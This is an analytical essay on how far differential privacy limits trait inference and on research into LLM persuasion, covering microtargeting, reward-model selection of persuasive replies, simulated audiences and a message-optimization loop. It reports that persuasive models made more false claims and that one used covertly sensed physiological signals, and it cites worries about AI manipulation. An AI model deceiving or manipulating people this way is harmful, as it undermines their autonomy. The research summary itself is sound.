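Differential privacy does not stop a reader from inferring one person's illness from other people's records. Suppose ten members of a household are exposed to a very contagious illness, so either all of them have it or none do. A health agency publishes the number of cases in the household with differentially private noise at epsilon 1, and the result is 9. That result is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely if the true number is 10 as if it is 0. A reader would conclude that everyone in the household is almost certainly ill, and a member would be no better off if she had withheld her own record.

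Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that no privacy guarantee can be both useful and free of assumptions about how the data were generated. Their later framework, Pufferfish, makes these assumptions explicit. The designer lists the secrets to protect, such as whether a given person is ill, and the beliefs an observer might plausibly hold about how people's data are related. For every belief on the list, the published result may change the odds between two versions of a secret by at most a factor of e^ε.

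The agency could meet this standard for the household at epsilon 1 by adding noise with an average size of ten people instead of one. This noise would make a count for a single household useless but hardly affect a count for a city. Protection against inferences from relatives or housemates can therefore require little loss of accuracy if the published figures cover many unrelated people.

Protecting people against inferences from a whole population is much harder. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) measures inferential privacy by the largest factor by which a published result can increase an observer's belief that someone's record has a particular value. If the observer considers people's records independent, inferential privacy is exactly as strong as the differential privacy guarantee. It remains fairly strong if the correlations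 are weak or each person is closely linked to only a few others. But it can be far weaker when the observer does not know a general fact, such as the rate of cancer among smokers. Learning that some smokers developed cancer then raises the observer's estimate for all the others, so the records of smokers who have never met are correlated.

Ghosh and Kleinberg show that in some large populations, raising epsilon slightly past a critical value greatly increases what an observer can infer. The same mathematics describes magnets, which can change abruptly at a critical temperature. For yes-or-no traits that are positively correlated, as inherited and contagious conditions tend to be, the worst case for privacy is adding Laplace noise to a total, which is one of the most common methods.

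Hiding a general pattern would defeat the purpose of the smoking study. Suppose the researchers want to publish the number of ill smokers while barely revealing whether the rate is 1% or 15%. Among 10,000 smokers, those rates correspond to about 100 and 1,500 cases. To keep the published number from shifting the odds between these two counts by more than a factor of e, the noise would have to average 1,400 people, or 14 percentage points, and the study could no longer show that smoking is dangerous. A larger study would not help, because with 100,000 smokers both the difference between the counts and the noise would be ten times as large.

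### Noise on the target's own features

Noise can limit an inference about a particular person if it is applied to that person's own features. This is local differential privacy. A device, such as a phone, takes the person's true features x and sends out only a randomized report y. For any two possible sets of features x and x′, and any report y, it must satisfy

P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

An observer who wants to know whether the person has a trait T uses Bayes' rule, here in the form of odds:

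P(T | y) / P(not T | y) = [ P(y | T) / P(y | not T) ] × [ P(T) / P(not T) ]

The last bracket is what the observer believed before seeing the report, and the one before it is how much the report changes the odds. If the report depends on the trait only through the features, P(y | T) is an average of P(y | x) over the features of people with the trait, and P(y | not T) is an average over the features of everyone else. All the values of P(y | x) are within a factor of e^ε of one another, so the two averages are too. The report therefore cannot raise or lower the odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

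This holds for any trait, including one nobody had thought of when the phone sent the report. It also holds no matter how capable the observer's model is or how many other people it has learned from. Ordinary differential privacy does not give the target this protection.

In the earlier example, 2% of people had an illness, and a flag based on their posts raised the probability for a flagged person to 15.5%. Suppose the phone itself computes the flag and reports it at epsilon 1, giving the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomized response, in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. If the phone reports a flag, the person has a 4.2% chance of being ill. No report at epsilon 1 could raise the probability above 5.3%.

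The company can still learn about the population. In the example, the true share of flagged people is 11.6%, and 32.3% of phones would report a flag. Because the company knows how often phones report the wrong answer, it can estimate the true share from the reported one. With 10,000 phones, the estimate's standard error would be about one percentage point, three times what it would be without the noise. Google has used local differential privacy to collect statistics on Chrome users' home pages, and Apple has used it to learn which emoji people type. A company can apply patterns learned this way to anyone whose features it sees without noise.

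The protection weakens as the phone sends more reports. Three features, each reported at epsilon 1, can together change the odds by a factor of e³, or about 20, which is more than the factor of nine from the original, unprotected flag. A person with hundreds of posts would need either a tiny epsilon for each one or a limit on how many the observer sees.

Differential privacy is also hard to apply to writing. To protect a whole post with a small epsilon, the phone would have to send a text chosen at random, with nearly the same odds whatever the person had written, so friends could not tell what the post said. Text anonymizers, which rewrite the revealing parts, keep the message readable but generally do not guarantee a limit on how much it reveals about the original. Adding noise cannot hide data from someone who has already seen the original, so it comes too late for old Reddit comments.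 A person also cannot add noise to a contact list that a friend uploads.

### What this means for LLMs

To train an LLM with differential privacy, a developer limits how much each training example can change the model at each step, and adds noise to the changes. The model then learns little from any single example but can still learn what many examples have in common. Differential privacy should therefore greatly reduce the chance that the model repeats a password that appeared once in its training data, but it would not stop the model from connecting hook turns with Melbourne, because many people have written about them.

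The protection for people in the training data depends on what the developer counts as one record. If each post is a record, someone with 500 posts has a combined guarantee of 500 times epsilon, which is almost worthless unless epsilon is tiny. If everything by one person is a single record, the guarantee covers that person's whole history. Counting by person should make it harder for a model to recognize individual writers, which Claude Fable 5.2 did with peer reviewers and Reddit users, because recognition relies mainly on other writing by the same person. A model can infer a stranger's age or income from their style without having seen their other writing.

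Neither choice extends the training guarantee to text that someone gives the model after training. If a persuader pastes a target's posts into a prompt, the model receives the target's features without any noise.

Differentially private training could still weaken trait inference if the noise made the model less capable in general. Developers have good reason to reduce that loss, and as they succeed, the inferences should become more accurate again. No published study appears to have measured how well LLMs trained this way infer traits. The closest evidence comes from Jayaraman and Evans, who tested much smaller networks and found that training at epsilon 1 gave the people they targeted no measurable protection.

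## Does knowing a person's traits make a message more persuasive?

A company that has correctly inferred a stranger's traits must still use them to write a more persuasive message. In most experiments, tailoring a message to its recipient has made it little more persuasive than a good message written for everybody. Tailoring can help only to the extent that people differ in which message persuades them most, and on political questions they seem not to differ much.

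### How much targeting can add

Suppose an audience has two groups of equal size, A and B, and a campaign has two messages. The table shows how many points each message moves each group's opinion.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 4.5 |
| Group B | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 |

A campaign that knows nothing about individuals should send everyone message 1, for an average of 5 points. A campaign that knows each person's group can send message 1 to A and message 2 to B, for an average of 5.5. Perfect knowledge therefore adds half a point. In general, if τₘ(x) is the effect of message m on a person with traits x, and E is the average over the audience,

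gain from targeting = E[ maxₘ τₘ(x) ] − maxₘ E[ τₘ(x) ]

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the effect of the best single message.

Real inferences contain errors. If the campaign guesses each person's group correctly with probability q, the average effect is

½ [6q + 4.5(1 − q)] + ½ [5q + 4(1 − q)] = 4.25 + 1.25q

At 80% accuracy this comes to 5.25, so getting a fifth of the guesses wrong removes half of the gain. At 60% it comes to 5, and at any lower accuracy the campaign would do better to ignore its guesses. A campaign that knows how reliable its guesses are can avoid the loss by sending message 2 only to people who are more than 60% likely to be in group B.

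Better inference cannot raise the result above 5.5, because the differences between the groups set that limit. If message 1 moved group B by 5.5 points instead of 4, it would be the best message for both groups, and knowing who belonged to which group would not help the campaign choose a message. That knowledge could still help the campaign decide whom to contact, as in the earlier example of an illness that affects 2% of people. This separate gain matters most when each contact is expensive.

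### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for targeting by personality comes from advertising. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues described Facebook campaigns that showed different versions of an advertisement to people whose Likes suggested different personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Generated Ads* that people's behaviour changed substantially when the appeal fitted their traits.

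Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that people were not randomly assigned to see one version or the other. Within each audience, Facebook's delivery system targets the people most likely to respond to a particular advertisement. Those who saw a matching version may therefore have differed in other ways from those who saw a mismatched one.

Comparing matched with mismatched advertisements also exaggerates the benefit of targeting. In the example above, matched messages have an average effect of 5.5 points and mismatched ones 4.25, a difference of 1.25. The true gain is only 0.5 points, because a campaign without personal data would send everyone the best general message rather than a mismatched one.

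Meguellati and colleagues asked 400 people to compare advertisements by an LLM and by human experts, written for people high in openness or neuroticism. People with the matching trait chose the LLM's advertisements 51.1% of the time, about as often as the experts'. In a second experiment, with 800 people, the advertisements instead used general principles of persuasion meant to work on almost anyone, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and the LLM had a clear advantage, with 59.1% of choices. Both experiments compare writers, so neither measures how much more persuasive an advertisement becomes when it is matched to a trait.

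### Political messages

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues came closer to the comparison in the formula. They tested political advertisements on survey participants, used machine learning to work out which advertisement suited which people, and compared targeting with simpler strategies. Targeting did better, but mainly on one of the two policy issues. Targeting people by more than one characteristic brought no further gain.

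An LLM given a profile usually has no such test results. It writes a new message from general knowledge about people of that kind, and the new message may be weaker than the general one it replaces. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor political messages to up to nine personal attributes. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, these messages were on average no more effective than a well-crafted general message.

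*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports the same pattern. Of the studies it reviewed, three measured how targeted LLM messages affected attitudes, and none showed a significant difference. People did rate messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their personality. A favourable rating is weaker evidence than a changed opinion, because people can admire an argument without accepting it.

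*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025) reports a trial of live online debates. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had basic facts about them, such as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent about two-thirds of the time. Without them, its lead was smaller and could have been due to chance.

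The two-thirds figure compares an AI that has a profile with people who do not, so it combines the advantage of the AI with that of the profile. Isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and the trial was small for that purpose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each of the trial's comparisons between GPT-4 and humans.

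### What else makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran a test large enough to detect small gains. Across three experiments, 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 LLMs for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The LLM argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

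The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. In the simplest, they put the person's starting opinion and written explanation of it into the LLM's instructions. The other two added nine more facts about the person, including age, education, political party and trust in AI. In one, the researchers trained the LLM on conversations paired with these facts. In the other, they gave the facts to a second model, which chose among the LLM's possible replies.

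Averaged over all methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about a twentieth. Estimates for particular methods and groups of models ranged from −0.20 to 0.94. The researchers point out that even a small effect can matter at scale, and a campaign that already has the data can personalize millions of conversations at little cost.

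Smaller studies could easily have missed such an effect. One of the comparisons had about 8,900 participants and a margin of error of 0.65 points. With 300 participants, the margin would have been about 3.5 points, too wide to distinguish a gain of 0.43 from no gain or from a gain of 3.

Several other changes made more difference than personalization:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
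| Reward model, used with commercial LLMs | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, used with open LLMs | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The figure for computation comes from a trend line across all the models. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models alone, which developers had refined in different ways after the main training. In an earlier study of single written messages, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models and found that the gains in persuasiveness from greater size diminished sharply.

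### A model of other people's reactions

The reward model in the table applies population-level inference directly to persuasion. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a participant's opinion would move. During a new conversation, the LLM produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

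With this help, the effect of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model that can run on a laptop, rose from 5.9 points to 9.0. That put it level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 without the help. In half of the conversations the reward model also had the person's profile, but this accounts for less than half a point of the average gain on open models. Most of the gain came from data on how other people had reacted to similar replies.

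Profiles may help more when a model has learned from real reactions how to use them. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, giving it a profile added about 0.9 points. Without the reward model, profiles added between 0.02 and 0.25. But for the commercial models in the third experiment, profiles added less with the reward model (0.35 points) than without it (0.77). The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the reward model makes profiles more useful.

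Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results support theories that people differ only a little in how they respond to political messages. The models might also have made poor use of the profiles, in which case the true limit is higher than 0.43. Learning which messages persuade which people takes a lot of data. At this study's precision, a campaign would need about 3,700 people from group B to measure the difference between the two messages in that group to within one point. It would need the same number from every other group, unless simulated audiences could replace some of these people.

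Telling the models to supply facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tested. Two strategies that focus more on the individual did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, lowered the effect by 0.78 points, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, lowered it by 1.53. The researchers caution that people might use these strategies better than an LLM does.

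More persuasive conversations generally contained more factual claims, and those claims were less often true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making so many claims may run out of reliable facts.

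### Appeals written for the wrong reader

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested how people respond to messages personalized for someone else. Participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity. Some posts addressed the reader's own group, some were general, and some addressed the opposite group, so an older, religious, right-wing man might read an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-wing woman. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the others.

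In the first experiment, with 658 people, fitted posts raised no more money than general ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, fitted posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, general posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Better human writing might explain why personalization helped in the second experiment, but the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts.

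Whether personalizing posts from imperfect guesses would have helped depends on the measure. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts on a seven-point scale, giving fitted posts an average of 4.93, general ones 4.94 and mismatched ones 4.55. By this measure, personalization had no benefit, and wrong guesses made posts less persuasive. On donations, mismatched posts did almost as well as general ones, so even a sender who was usually wrong would have gained by personalizing. The experiment was also a severe test of errors, because mismatched posts were wrong about several traits at once, while a typical inference error concerns only one.

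The stakes were tiny, and the posts competed for the same ten cents, so a post fitted to a person's traits could succeed partly by taking money from another charity. That would matter to fundraisers competing for donations, but it does not show that personalization makes people more generous.

### Beating experts by supplying more information

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that LLMs were more persuasive than skilled people, who can read their audience. Both argued by text for positions on ten British policy questions, and the researchers instructed the LLMs to supply information. Neither side's method relied on a personal profile, which suggests that profiles are not essential to persuasion.

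The LLMs moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

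The gap closed only when the researchers made the LLMs write at roughly human length and speed. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the LLMs without these limits wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the LLMs did as well as the coached debaters, and their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

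This is strong evidence that the quantity of information matters, but it isn't conclusive, because shorter, slower replies also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. Those ratings fell about half as much as their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned.

The researchers offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more. One is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person is receptive to. If so, including more claims can replace targeting. In the two-group example, a conversation could include both messages. If each person responded to the stronger one and ignored the other, the average effect would be 5.5 points, the same as with perfect targeting, even though the campaign knew nothing about anyone.

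The advantage extended to small donations. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years did. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

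### Why the results conflict

Evidence on targeting was already mixed before LLMs. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) cites a proposal by Teeny and colleagues that researchers ask when targeting works rather than whether it does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* adds that a sender with a profile of the recipient has every option that a sender without one has, and more. By that logic, targeting done well can never do worse than a general message, so the useful question is how much it adds under which conditions.

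In most of these experiments, the persuader received traits that participants had reported themselves, so the results show how much nearly perfect inference would add to a message's persuasiveness. Inferred traits contain errors and would usually add less.

Conversation also makes a profile less useful, because a chatbot can adapt to what people tell it. If a woman says she opposes a tax because it would hurt her small shop, she has supplied the most relevant fact about herself, and a profile can add only what she has not mentioned. In the 2025 experiments, the models without profiles could also adapt in this way, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds beyond that. GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points with a 200-word message and 3.6 points more in conversation. Some of that difference may come from adapting to the person, and some from having room for more information.

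The profiles in these tests were also crude. None of the models had a person's private messages, purchases or years of chat history, which might have shown what that person fears or whom they trust. A profile built from such data could reveal larger differences between people than age and party do. It could also add little, if a few facts about a person's existing opinions already capture most of what matters for persuasion. The experiments described here don't show which is true.

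There is slight evidence that a person's momentary state can be more useful for persuasion than their lasting traits. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. When the model received these signals without the person's knowledge, participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than when it did not receive them. Over the whole study, including conversations after the researchers disclosed the sensing, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

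However, the model received the signals together with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it received neither in the comparison condition. The instructions alone might therefore have produced some of the effect. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which might have made it sound more confident.

Persuasion may affect actions and opinions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used conversational AI to raise the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. According to the study of expert persuaders, information-dense conversations in this earlier work were less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes. If information matters less for actions, knowing the person might matter more, but the donation experiments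 are weak evidence on that point.

Targeting can help far more when people want different things. Suppose half of a shop's customers own dogs and the other half own cats. An advertisement for dog food persuades 4% of the dog owners and none of the cat owners, and one for cat food does the reverse. Showing everyone the same advertisement persuades 2% of customers. Perfect targeting persuades 4%, and targeting with 80% accuracy persuades 3.2%. Even targeting with 55% accuracy persuades 2.2%, slightly more than no targeting, whereas in the political example it would have done harm.

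## Can a model predict what persuades people in general?

A persuader can predict how people in general will respond to a message and use those predictions to find the best single message for everyone. This requires no data about the individuals being persuaded, so hiding one's posts or refusing a questionnaire gives no protection. The cap on gains from targeting does not apply either, because a better message can raise the effect on the whole audience.

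LLMs are now fairly good at predicting which way an experiment will come out and which treatments will have larger effects. But they overestimate the size of these effects, and researchers have rarely tested whether they can predict which of several messages on the same issue will be most persuasive, which is the choice a persuader faces.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message and others do not. The effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could predict such effects. They collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate how people would answer under each condition. Across 476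 effects, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

The team later published an expanded version in *Nature*. Accuracy stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. But its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, stresses this in a commentary. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the ranking of messages, so the error matters less to someone choosing a message than to someone deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

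The 0.85 correlation may still overstate how well GPT-4 would choose between messages on a single topic, which is what a persuader usually needs to do. Some of the correlation could come from predicting which topics people change their minds about more easily. Megastudies are a closer test because they compare many treatments on the same outcome. In 15 of them, GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results, though about as strongly as expert forecasters' predictions did.

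Model capability made a large difference at first. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), models forecast the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-4's correlation was so high that later models had little room to improve on that measure.

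Models can often predict the results of field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments. Accuracy was lower on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political persuasion.

Predicting which people a message will persuade seems harder than predicting its average effect. *The AI interviewer* describes a test by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Targeting depends on finding interactions, such as when a message works on young people but not on old people.

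### Simulated individuals

Another approach is to simulate particular people and try messages on the simulations. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. They also answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares its answers to a general social survey with each person's own:

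| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The study first became known for a figure of 85%, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by the consistency of people's own answers. On the current figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by that measure. In the economic games, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average.

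These simulations require hours of interviews with each person, so they cannot model a stranger. But a persuader could interview a reference population of volunteers once, then use simulations of them to test messages meant for everyone else. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, a thousand volunteers would cost $60,000.

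The five experiments are the most direct evidence on this use. The sizes of the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, though five studies are too few to establish much. Even the best-informed simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those based on demographics by 8.2. For one experiment that had no detectable effect on real people, simulations built from demographics showed a significant positive effect, and those built from survey answers showed a significant negative one. A persuader relying on either would have chosen a message based on an effect that was not detected in real people.

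In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) obtained weaker results with "digital twins", which are simulations of individual people built from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was about 0.20. The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real average, an error that the researchers equate to polling only about ten people. This error would cancel out when comparing two messages if it were the same for both, but it may not be.

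The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and measures, and because Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

### What simulated audiences get wrong

Simulated people are more alike than real people. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, simulations based on demographics had 70% of the spread of real people's answers, and adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

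But the simulations also exaggerate the differences between groups and tend to make some opinions look almost universal, according to Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), written for the Pew Research Center. Its companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that errors were especially common for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. Both faults would follow from the reliance on stereotypes described earlier. A persuader who trusted the simulation could pay to target groups separately even though they would have responded equally well to the same message.

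The direction of group differences is easier to predict. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that predicted the direction correctly 84.3% of the time in opinion surveys, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A conventional statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%. The system can run on a laptop, so a small campaign could afford it.

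Models may also score well on published experiments because they have read about them. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The same doubt applies to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to simulate foreign-policy experiments from 2022 that tested well-known biases. In those experiments, people decided alone, in groups of equals or as advisers to a leader. For groups, the simulation got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

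The *Nature* paper reports accurate predictions for unpublished studies, so memory is not the whole explanation. But predicting the effect of a new message on a new issue is harder than most of these tests.

### Centaur

General-purpose LLMs learn about people mainly from what people write. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 participants made in 160 psychology experiments, transcribed into ordinary language.

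For each experiment, the researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured the probability the model gave to the choices those people made. Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialized psychological models. It also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those it was trained on, such as one on logical reasoning.

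In most of these tests, Centaur could see a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. But a persuader needs to know how people will react to a message nobody has sent yet. Binz and colleagues let Centaur generate whole sequences of choices in three tasks and found them similar to human ones, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) concludes that behaviour Centaur generates by itself differs systematically from human data. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins on Centaur than when they used GPT models.

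*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a match in behaviour shows that Centaur works as a human mind does. This matters to an advertiser only because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail on something new. But in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on Centaur's simulated participants, and some of their findings also held in human experiments that the agents had not seen. Centaur's training tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, are still very different from political argument.

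### A loop for improving messages

A persuader could combine these methods. An LLM writes many messages, simulated people score them, the persuader sends the best to real people, and their responses improve the simulation for the next round.

Suppose the true effects of possible messages follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted effects have a correlation r with the true ones. If the persuader generates n messages and sends the one with the highest prediction, its expected effect is

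μ + r × σ × zₙ

Here zₙ is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 4.86 for a million. If the average message moves opinion by 5 points and σ is 1 point, the results are:

| Messages generated | Effect if r = 0.5 | Effect if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
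| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 9.9 |

Going from one message to 100 increases the gain more than going from 100 to a million. Doubling r doubles the gain in every row, so improving the simulation soon helps more than adding messages.

Simulation saves the most money at the scoring step. At the precision of the 2025 chatbot study, comparing 100 messages on real people to within one point would take about 185,000 participants. Using simulations to cut the list to ten first would reduce that to about 18,500. Individual reactions, like life outcomes, are hard to predict, but average reactions are easier because chance differences between people largely cancel out.

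Researchers have tested most of these steps on real people, though separately. Messages written by LLMs persuade people. Predicted effects match real ones well enough to be useful for ranking messages, including harmful ones. According to Bickley, the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose among existing ones.

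The selection step has also worked on real people with the reward model described earlier, though that model had learned from real conversations, not simulated ones. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tested learning from responses in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions even for studies they had not seen. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers to a small human sample sometimes improved the estimate of an effect. No published experiment appears to have run the complete loop on real people for several rounds.

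### Persuading simulated people

Several researchers now test persuasion only on simulated people. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs try to influence simulated clients in debates, psychological consultations and everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played every client from a written profile and scored the persuasion from 1 to 9. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 5.79. Giving the persuaders the client's profile raised the scores for persuasive effect by 18% on average.

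With real people, personalization increased a chatbot's persuasive effect by only about 5%. The measures differ, but simulated clients may also be unrealistically sensitive to tailoring. A simulated client has little of the history and other opinions that a real person has beyond any profile, so an argument that fits its profile fits nearly everything about it. In debates, DeepSeek-v3.2 as persuader still got about a third of the improvement when given a profile chosen to be as unlike the client as possible, so some of the gain did not depend on having the right profile.

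Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients with people. They had the simulated client rewrite the last reply in real Reddit debates, then scored the result. Those scores would rank a debate that had changed the user's mind above one that had not 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuader that talked to simulations of the same people. The scores for persuasive effect on the people and on their simulations had a correlation of 0.45, which is too weak to show that a method that works on the simulated clients will work on people.

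### Would much better models of people be much more persuasive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently advanced AI could become extraordinarily good at social manipulation, partly by modelling human psychology. In the loop, such a system would raise both r and n. It might also find messages unlike anything people have written. Under the bell-curve assumption, extremely effective messages are extremely rare. If they are more common, a long search with an accurate simulation would produce far larger gains than those in the table.

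In *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responds to the experiments in which LLMs out-persuaded debaters and canvassers. He warns that whoever controls such systems could change society. Even an advantage of a few points might be enough for that, if one group could use it in millions of conversations and its opponents could not.

The argument that gains level off rests mainly on two results already described. Larger models bring diminishing returns in single written messages, and LLMs lost their lead over coached debaters when limited to human length and speed, which suggests that the lead did not come from a deeper understanding of the listener. The table also supports the argument, since each further gain requires many times more messages. Listeners limit the gains too, because they have prior commitments, hear opposing arguments and forget much of what persuaded them.

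A large jump is still possible. Developers have rarely trained models on whether real people changed their minds, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the reward model, and a curve based on model size could miss gains like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. For now, the evidence suggests that better prediction brings modest gains in short written exchanges about policy. There is much less evidence about long relationships with a chatbot.

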